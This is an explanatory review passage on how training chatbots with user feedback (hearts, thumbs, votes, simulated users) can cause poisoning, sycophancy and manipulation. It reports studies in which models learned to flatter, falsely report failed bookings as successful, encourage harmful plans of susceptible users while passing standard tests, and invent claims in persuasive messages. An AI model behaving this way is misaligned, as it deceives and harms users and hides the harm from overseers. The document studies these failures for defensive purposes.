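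The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as chatbots usually do. With moderate amounts of malicious data, it returned to its earlier answers about the false news and some invented facts. When the researchers made half of 10,000 examples malicious, it gave the planted answer only 16% of the time. Computer code was a serious exception, as 200 malicious examples among 2,000 led the model to write an insecure version of a program in 60% of its answers. It was easier to make the model favour a bad habit it already had than to teach it a new falsehood.

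These experiments used small open models with about 7 billion parameters, mostly trained with one method. Commercial chatbots may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine, so it is uncertain whether the same votes would change them. The models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such a test could miss the damage.

Hillel and colleagues call for better auditing and filtering but did not test any defences. Developers can first limit how much one account influences the shared model, much as Cobot's separate learners limited the influence of its heaviest trainers. A limit like this is less effective against someone with many accounts or a group that votes together, a threat that Community Notes also faces. Developers can also compare a retrained model with the previous version on sensitive facts and secure programming before releasing it, and look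 for subjects on which a few accounts give nearly all the feedback.

Those few accounts may belong to the only users who know the subject. If a handful of specialists correct a chatbot's answers about a rare disease, their votes will look as concentrated as an attack. Suspicious feedback should therefore go to someone who can check the claim, instead of being deleted automatically. Ju and colleagues suggest that helpful users could do some of this work, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandalism.

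## Hearts and thumbs in chat assistants

Sincere users can reward the wrong thing, and filtering out trolls, as the BlenderBot team tried to do, doesn't prevent that. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI each described a chat assistant it had trained partly on users' approval. Meta's assistant became more cheerful and began saying goodbye at odd moments. OpenAI's new version of ChatGPT flattered people so heavily that the company started withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

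### Training a model to predict hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold one of its messages to give it a heart. About one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain how Meta turned these hearts into a reward.

They chose hearts because the meaning is clear and because people who gave more of them were more likely to come back. When a new user's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the same increase went with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs-down, with 7% lower odds. The researchers allowed for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day, but the results don't show that the messages with hearts brought people back, since someone who already likes the product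 will probably both give hearts and return.

The training data consisted of a million messages, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. In an ordinary sample of that size, only about 1,000 messages would have hearts, and a model could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of messages with hearts to 10%. This inflates the model's estimates, so a predicted chance of 50% means a real chance of about 0.9%, but it doesn't change the ranking of messages that an agent learns from.

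The resulting reward model had 8 billion parameters. In later conversations, it scored a random message that had received a heart higher than a random one that hadn't 85% of the time. It also predicted how well whole versions of the chatbot would do. Across ten earlier versions, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on real users. That is a strong correlation, although Meta withheld the underlying figures. Meta also hadn't trained those versions to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show that the predictions would hold once training had raised the score.

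The reward model gave its highest scores to warm, encouraging messages, many of them farewells, and was poor at telling true statements from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Han and colleagues tried to remove such cases from the training data, but this barely helped.

### How much should a heart count?

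To keep the hearts from dominating, Han and colleagues combined them with two other rewards. One measured helpfulness, using a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices between pairs of answers. The other penalised unsafe answers. The chatbot, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, wrote four answers to each prompt. Training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with the usual penalty for changing too much from the original model.

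The researchers trained three versions, with weights on hearts of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so a warm but useless answer to a prompt meant for hearts seems to have received no penalty for being useless.

Meta then ran a live A/B test, randomly assigning users to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

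| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per million prompts, live | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

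The heart model's average score rose by 18% and 33%, and actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions fall within the live test's margins of error, so the heart model still worked fairly well after training. But those margins are wide. With the smaller heart weight, the gain could be anything from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million prompts. The true uncertainty is larger still, because this range assumes that every prompt is independent, and one person may send dozens.

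Han and colleagues write that hearts rose by up to 28% while the model maintained its helpfulness and safety. This is too generous, because the version with the 28% rise also had the largest drop in helpfulness. They describe the drop as 16%, but percentages mean little for Bradley–Terry scores. The drop was 0.25 points, which means that an annotator would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time, or about 52% with the smaller heart weight. The loss is modest in both cases, and the 28% rise amounts to 280 extra hearts per million prompts.

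Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people had already given most of them. Because someone who asks the chatbot about tax and never gives a heart has almost no influence on this reward, training on hearts adjusts the shared assistant to suit its most affectionate conversations.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

People often give a heart as a pleasant conversation ends. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model could not distinguish farewells from what made the conversations pleasant, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye too early. Of the two versions trained on hearts, the one that gave them more weight responded to a user's gibberish by wishing the person well and saying goodbye turn after turn. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions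 as the original chatbot.

Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the version with the smaller weight. But the share of its messages containing "bye" nearly tripled, and in one of their examples it responds to a greeting by telling the user how nice it was to chat.

But the goodbyes can't account for most of the gain in hearts. In the version with the larger weight, about 2% more of the replies contained "bye". If each of these was twice as likely to earn a heart, they would have raised the total by only about 2%, and it rose by 28%. The rest probably came from the more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found both by reading the replies and with an automatic measure of sentiment. Deleting every "bye" would therefore have removed the most obvious change in the replies but left most of the reward's effect.

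A cheerful tone may be an improvement for someone who wants company. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer has already scored well on helpfulness, so that cheerfulness doesn't replace useful answers. A goodbye could then be rewarded at the natural end of a conversation, but not when it is needless. They did not test this rule, and it would work only if the helpfulness model were hard to exploit.

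### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

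OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second and more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), it said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of these changes was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

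According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the thumbs ratings "likely" amplified the problem. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened in general.

Adding a new reward can weaken the influence of an old one without changing it. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.63. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.65. The order changes when the weight on thumbs passes 25%, even though the main reward's scores stay the same. Other changes to the training could also move a model past such a point, which may be why changes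 that looked harmless separately caused trouble in combination.

OpenAI has not said what weights it used, and its two posts don't report a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs reward. It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs was. In the first post, OpenAI says it already used thumbs to shape its models' behaviour, while in the second it describes an additional reward introduced in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used thumbs in some other way. Thumbs plausibly contributed to the sycophancy, but the published evidence is not enough to show how much.

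### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

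The live test was a poor check on this reward. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by users' choices between two answers and by how people use the product. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that counts those ratings. A useful check has to measure something the reward leaves out.

An experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggests that approval can be misleading. People who received sycophantic answers rated their quality 0.38 points higher than people who received other answers, and rated their own likelihood of returning 0.51 points higher. They also trusted the AI more. But they became more convinced that they were in the right, by 1.08 points, and less inclined to make amends, by 0.53 points. Both a thumbs-up and a measure of return visits would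 record that such a person was pleased.

This complicates the plan in OpenAI's first post to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term measures may detect flattery that people soon tire of, but not flattery they keep enjoying. Training on Reddit votes had a less consistent effect on sycophancy. Experiments with simulated users, some of whom reward manipulation, let researchers study more extreme cases without exposing anyone to them.

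The other measures in the two posts mostly concern the decision to release a model. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, take its hands-on testers more seriously, and treat problems with personality or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when live tests look good. It also announced an optional early testing phase for some releases and more ways for users to choose a personality. OpenAI didn't commit to removing thumbs ratings from training in either post. It describes them as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

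Some outside accounts make firmer claims than OpenAI did. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on thumbs ratings, and that testers had been told to focus on tone and style. OpenAI's second post gives an "early assessment" of several interacting changes, and mentions the testers' concern about tone but no instruction to focus on it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the episode as part of a wider pattern in which models exploit the quirks of the people who judge them. This general explanation fits what OpenAI described but adds no evidence about this update.

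*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users blamed its sycophancy on training on human feedback, others suspected a deliberate plan to keep people engaged, and others held users themselves responsible. OpenAI's posts partly support the first theory. They describe the sycophancy as unintended, and the users who suspected a deliberate plan had no inside knowledge to contradict that.

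### Learning from a thumb without a second answer

Meta's hearts and OpenAI's thumbs each rate a single answer, with no second answer to the same question for comparison. When an annotator compares two answers to the same question, the question, the user and the earlier conversation are identical, so only the answers can explain the choice. But a thumbs-down on a tax answer and a thumbs-up on a birthday poem might mean that the poem was better written, or that people were in a worse mood when they asked about taxes.

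Han and colleagues trained their reward model on single labels, then supplied the missing alternatives by having it compare four new answers to the same prompt. To test how much accuracy is lost by training on single labels, they took a public set of paired comparisons, randomly discarded one answer from each pair and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing the better answer than one trained on the pairs, and the difference became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

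That test was easier than real life, though. The labels came from people who had seen both answers, and one of the two was discarded at random. In a real chat, users choose which answers to rate, and their reasons for clicking a thumb may have little to do with the last message.

Another method needs no reward model. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) train the language model directly on single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO likewise compares each answer with a reference point instead of with a second answer.

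The method needs two numbers. The first, r, is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began. The second, z, estimates how far the model has drifted in general. To calculate z, the program pairs each prompt with an answer to some other prompt in the same batch and averages the change in those answers' log-probabilities, counting a negative average as zero. For a desirable answer, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

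loss = w × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r − z))))

For an undesirable answer, r and z swap places. The weight w sets how much each kind of example counts, and β, usually 0.1, controls how quickly the loss levels off. The loss is small when a liked answer has gained more probability than the model's general drift, or a disliked answer has gained less.

Suppose a user gave an answer a thumbs-up, and training has made that answer 20 times more likely, so r is about 3. If z is 1, w is 1 and β is 0.1, then β(r − z) is 0.2 and the loss is 0.45. If the user had given a thumbs-down instead, the loss would be 0.55. Making the liked answer 400 times more likely than before training would raise r to about 6 and reduce the loss to 0.38. But if z also rose by 3, because the model had drifted equally far on unrelated answers, the loss would stay at 0.45. The loss therefore falls most when the model learns what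 distinguishes this answer from unrelated ones.

KTO also limits the influence of labels that are hard to fit. If a liked answer has become so unlikely that β(r − z) is −6, it affects the model about a hundredth as strongly as the answer in the example. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects the model from mislabelled data but can also make it ignore difficult but correct examples. For the same reason, KTO might neglect a sincere vote from someone with unusual tastes, as the troll filters did.

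Thumbs-up and thumbs-down rarely come in equal numbers, so the weights have to correct for the imbalance. If there are ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making each thumbs-up count 10 to 15 times as much. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, a guide to a widely available version of the method, suggests a slightly narrower range, here 10 to about 13. If developers treated every message without a heart as undesirable, each heart, including those tapped by accident, would have to count about a thousand times as much as a message without one.

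In their own tests of KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a public data set, keeping only one answer per prompt and so discarding 72% of the data. GPT-4 rated the model's answers above the data set's reference answers 63% of the time. The figure was 60% for a model trained on all the pairs with direct preference optimization, the method used in ComPO. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't prove that KTO is better, but it shows that pairs aren't essential. Other researchers have since adopted KTO for different purposes. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

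These tests again used feedback collected for research. KTO lets a model learn from a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it can't distinguish whether the user clicked because the answer was true, because it was flattering or because the conversation was over.

### Meta's second look at user signals

By March 2026, another team at Meta had become more cautious. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The product is meant to be engaging, so one might expect users' reactions to be the ideal reward. The team did train models to predict whether a user would give a heart or a thumb, write feedback or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Yet it concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

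- People often don't react when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, but give a thumbs-up to the final answer. The reward then favours long answers over useful questions.
- People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a very different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, such as making images. A reward model can predict thumbs by recognising the kind of request, much as KARMA's second reward model could use the subreddit.
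- The reward model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already sounded earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues link the second problem to ChatGPT's sycophancy. They infer this link, since OpenAI doesn't say in its posts when in a conversation people click, but Meta's experience with goodbyes makes it plausible.

The team made paid annotators' comparisons the main reward and no longer trained the model directly to increase users' approval. It dropped hearts but kept two other user signals, the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user would continue, as extra scores for choosing among several candidate answers. The model then learned from the chosen answers.

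Developers also need to limit how far they optimise for paid judgements. The twelfth version of Meta's chatbot beat its predecessor in about 71% of comparisons, according to a reward model trained on annotated conversations from real users. When Meta released it to the public, engagement fell. The team took this as a sign that the chatbot had learned to raise its reward-model score instead of pleasing people, and afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning. This rule of thumb comes from one product, but developers can apply it before release. Overall, seven of the eight versions that Meta tested on the public increased engagement.

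That success shows the team could give people more of what they would use, but because it was measured by engagement, it doesn't show that the conversations were good for them. A team can at least ask annotators whether an answer is true or harmful, which it can't learn by counting messages.

### What users know that other judges miss

The best argument for learning from users is that they know what they wanted. Annotators judge other people's conversations by a company's guidelines, and they aren't affected when a recipe fails or a program crashes. A user who reports that the code still doesn't run provides information that both the annotator and the model lacked.

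Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much such information helps. They studied written feedback, which is more informative than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions and had another model create 2,000 flawed versions by planting errors, such as reversing cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. They then asked a large and a small model to improve each flawed answer, with or without a simulated user's comment. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one.

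They repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The large model dealt with the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and in 89% when it saw it. For the small model, the figures were 26% and 53%. These figures are less certain because the AI judge that decided whether each new answer had addressed the complaint agreed only weakly with a person on the real conversations. The comparison also favours the model when it could read the complaint, because its answers were judged on whether they addressed it.

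When a strong AI judge compared the two improved answers without seeing the complaint, it often preferred the one written without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the real conversations in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem. For the large model's answers, the judge chose the one that fixed it just 34% of the time. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues got such mixed results from users' replies, because an AI judge that misses an error won't give credit for correcting it.

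The experiment tested whether a comment improves one answer, which is easier than using thousands of comments to train a model for everyone. Even sincere and accurate feedback may not apply to other users. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort the real complaints, it classified only 48% as relevant to everyone who asked the same question. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. The assistant should apply this for the rest of the conversation, but most people who ask for a pasta recipe don't want a vegan one.

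## Experiments with simulated users and audiences

Cause and effect are hard to establish in a community of real users. The update that made ChatGPT flatter people combined several changes, and Cobot's creators had only one LambdaMOO to test it in. Researchers can restart a simulated community from the same point as often as they like, changing one thing each time. They can also train an agent that encourages people to gamble or drink, without exposing real people to it. In most of these experiments, a language model plays the users. It receives a description of a person, reads the agent's output and rates it as that person might, so the results depend on how closely its ratings resemble those of real people.

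### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked whether training on users' approval could produce manipulation as well as flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and gave it four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy:** a user describes a harmful temptation, such as gambling or violence, and wants encouragement.
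- **Booking:** a user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error.
- **Advice:** a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who try it have a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
- **Politics:** a user asks a question that reveals their opinions.

In most tasks, another copy of Llama played the user and rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the simulator assigned to each one. For example, probabilities of 20% for a 7, 50% for an 8 and 30% for a 9 produced a reward of 8.1. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They used this method because the simulators were very bad at following instructions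 to give feedback only occasionally, as real users do.

They then updated the chatbot with KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The new version held more conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to give them. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked about taking medicine from work to sell, and the chatbot called the plan clever. In the booking task, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of their plans. It also agreed with extreme political views and left out the drawbacks of harmful activities, an omission that made simulated users much more likely to try them.

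The speed surprised the researchers because the original model gave almost no harmful answers except in the advice task, and the training method could only reinforce answers the model happened to produce. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became significantly more harmful after the same kind of training.

These results show what can happen when users approve of something that isn't in their interests, but not how often users do so. Williams and colleagues conceded that it is unrealistic to simulate a booking tool that keeps failing, or a world in which harmful choices lead to better ratings. They also doubted that everyone who talks to a chatbot about an addiction would reward it for encouraging the addiction, so they ran the therapy task again with a mixed population of simulated users.

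### When one user in fifty rewards manipulation

In the mixed population, "gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice.

An invented example shows how targeting gameable users can raise the average rating. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while the rest rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 7.92, and encouraging everyone earns 2.14. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving the rest sound advice earns 8.02. The advantage is just 0.1 points, but the reward includes no penalty for this targeting.

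Training only on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations may have magnified this advantage. Among 160 conversations, about three would involve gameable users, but only ten would count as thumbs-up. If all three were among those ten, 2% of the users would supply 30% of the positive examples.

The chatbot could tell the users apart because each conversation began with notes about the person, like those in a chat assistant's memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the researchers replaced these descriptions with a favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage people who liked red. When the notes and opening messages were identical, it had to judge from the rest of the conversation and was less accurate, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of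 those with other users.

Paid annotators are harder to target in this way. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. But a user's messages help the model predict what that user will reward.

Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, even when all users were gameable. When only 2% were gameable, the trained model no longer differed from the original on these tests. The tests didn't include the kinds of user that triggered the behaviour, so a developer would have needed to examine conversations like those used in training to find it.

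Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, which they call "motivated reasoning". But written reasoning doesn't necessarily show how a model reached its answer, so it can't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

### What safety data and filters could do

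The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by adding two public data sets of human judgements about helpful and safe answers to the training data. This had little effect on the therapy task, even when the added data made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone.

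Filtering out harmful conversations before training worked better. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, checked each conversation. The researchers tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, and a five-point harm scale where they removed anything scoring above 2. They also tried using the harmful conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best.

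In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about successful bookings. The chatbot instead learned to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather, and the filter often failed to flag this as harmful. The filter detected harm well in the therapy and political conversations, yet the chatbot could still become harmful by learning from borderline examples that passed. Filtering does not remove the incentive to please users, so training favours answers that please them and pass the filter.

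Pooling feedback from different groups wouldn't have solved this problem, because the chatbot already learned from all its users together. But pooling can stop separate models from drifting towards their own audiences. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) used survey data to simulate political preferences. They trained one copy of a model on feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and another on the reverse.

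The two copies then gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new questions that divide the parties, depending on the base model. Some of this disagreement may have been random, and the researchers didn't train two copies on the same audience to measure how much. But in every run, the copies differed on average in the direction of their audiences' politics. In a smaller test with one run per condition, replacing each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population reduced the disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%.

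A single model trained on pooled feedback can still treat people differently. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that stated each user's party, Mistral-7B learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to roughly a fifth of new questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so for only 3% to 4%. This was an exploratory test with one run per model, but it suggests that the amount of targeting depends strongly on the base model.

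### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from descriptions of electronic products, campaign speeches from biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles. The messages had to appeal to an audience but stay true to the source. El and Zou use the title to mean competitive success that sacrifices good behaviour.

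For each source, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, who each explained what they thought and picked one message. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message the majority chose. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, which could show what parts of a message had worked.

The table gives the results of text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% would mean no gain. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged. It flagged sales messages for misrepresentation, and election and social media messages for adding unsupported figures.

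| Setting | Model | Win rate after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist language in campaign speeches also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Social media posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour rose from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama.

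El and Zou's abstract links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from differently trained versions of Llama. One version gained 6.3 percentage points in win rate with 5.7% more misrepresentation, and the other gained 5.9 points with 14% more. The abstract's election figures likewise combine one model's gain in votes with another's increase in disinformation.

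Llama's 14% increase on the sales task is weaker evidence than it appears, because flagged pitches rose only from about 23 to about 27 across 1,024 test products. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the original and trained models had the same rate, 2.54%, so the whole increase comes from the other check. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much firmer. Flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49, with similar figures in every check, though Llama's rate fell on the same task.

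The results also depend on the definitions used. GPT-4o flagged "disinformation" when a message contained a number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. This test caught a post that raised a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80, but it would miss an invented quotation and could flag a harmless calculation. For sales, GPT-4o judged whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive business practices. That test addresses false claims about a product only indirectly, such as a trained model's unsupported statement that a watch case was made of silicone.

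El and Zou checked 20 of GPT-4o's decisions for each of five measures and agreed with 88 of the 100. Half of the messages they checked had been flagged, but misrepresentation was rare in the experiment. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest pitch in 100, false alarms could make up nearly half of the pitches it flagged from the original Llama model. El and Zou checked only ten unflagged pitches for misrepresentation, too few to rule out that error rate.

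The choice of simulated audience also affected what the models learned. El and Zou first used written character descriptions, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When they replaced these with random combinations of age, sex, education, income and location, training still raised win rates. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%.

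The researchers also asked people to compare product descriptions from Llama before and after training on text feedback. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the model became more persuasive to people as well as to GPT-4o-mini. The statistical test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats every choice as independent, although each participant made about 24. Participants didn't buy the products or find out whether the claims were true, so the experiment doesn't show that false claims caused their preference. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication.

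Competition in this experiment was limited because neither model had to respond to a rival that was also learning. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) comes closer to that by training language models to bargain for their own gain. Training either the buyer or the seller made it bargain more effectively and less honestly. When a single trained policy played both roles, it settled on one-sided deals that left the two sides with less in total than before training. This supports El and Zou's broader concern about competition but doesn't replicate their experiment, because the agents were rewarded for their own profit rather than an audience's approval.

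### Learning from likes without changing the model

An agent can also adapt to social rewards without training. In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) placed 30 agents, all run by GPT-4o mini, on a simulated social platform to discuss climate change. In each of 15 rounds, every agent took three actions, choosing among posting, commenting, sending a private message and doing nothing. The agents also liked or disliked one another's public messages.

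After each round, a program calculated rewards for goals such as social contact, finding new topics and emotional support. The agent's next prompt included its latest rewards and recent messages, which it could use to plan its next actions. This is called in-context learning. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, so the adaptation lasts only while the relevant information remains in the prompt. An agent would lose its new habits if someone erased its memory, whereas the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained would keep its habits in a new conversation.

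The reward for self-presentation combined posting with approval. With 30 agents, it was

R = (1 − β) × posts / actions + β × F

where F = ½ × (1 + tanh(net likes per post / 29)). Net likes are likes minus dislikes, 29 is the number of other agents, and tanh is a function that keeps the result within fixed limits. The designers choose β, between 0 and 1, to set how much approval matters.

This formula can reward an agent for posting too much. If β is 0.5, an agent that publishes one post liked by all 29 others and uses its other two actions for comments earns 0.61, while one that publishes three posts with no votes earns 0.75. Schneider and colleagues don't report that the agents exploited this, but a higher reward wouldn't necessarily mean that their posts had become more popular.

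Rewards generally rose over the 15 rounds. The reward for discovering new topics was the easiest to raise because agents earned it mainly by seeing new content, while rewards that depended on others' responses were harder to raise. In one version, another language model prompt acted as a "coach" and suggested whom to contact and what to discuss. This sped up early progress on some goals, but the final results were broadly similar with and without the coach.

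The simulation's rules caused some of the increase. Every agent had to post publicly in the first round, so none could earn the reward for comments and private messages until the second. The study was also small, with one discussion topic and few repetitions. It shows that a prompt can give an agent enough information to respond to social rewards, but it provides only limited evidence that agents learned to win approval.

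### How closely simulated raters resemble people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of simulated and real users. The researchers had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of a chatbot and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each participant using that person's profile. Across all participants, the simulated users ranked the four versions in the same order as the real ones. But a simulated user who held its own conversations chose the same favourite as its human counterpart only 32.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Showing the simulator the person's actual conversations raised this to 40.1%. People's own rankings and numerical ratings agreed on the favourite in 68.8% of cases.

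Simulated users therefore seem better at predicting average preferences than at predicting what a particular person will like. That lends some support to El and Zou's win rates, which are averages, and fits their test with real people. The weakness at predicting individual preferences is a bigger problem for the experiment on gameable users, where the result depends on differences between individuals. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* were also much more alike than the real participants, chose different topics and were more influenced by a chatbot's position on the screen.

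However, both groups tended to prefer more sycophantic answers, and the strength of this preference didn't differ significantly between them. Kirk and colleagues had tuned two of the chatbots on ratings that real people had given two years earlier. On a ten-point scale, these versions scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for presenting themselves as a friend than the versions without that tuning. This is evidence that training on people's approval can encourage flattery, although the change was far milder than the manipulation Williams and colleagues produced.

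Other comparisons show that the errors of simulated users vary with the task. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), simulated users gave uniformly positive feedback and made agents look more successful than they were with people, who expressed dissatisfaction when warranted. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users could make agents look either less or more successful than they were with people. On the hardest tasks, agents never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On a group of moderately difficult tasks, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users but 39.0% with people.

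Simulated users can also be harder to fool than people. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that simulated users often applied security rules too strictly or behaved more sensibly than real users. A manipulative agent might fail to fool them but succeed with real people, so a harmless result in simulation isn't enough to show that an agent is safe.

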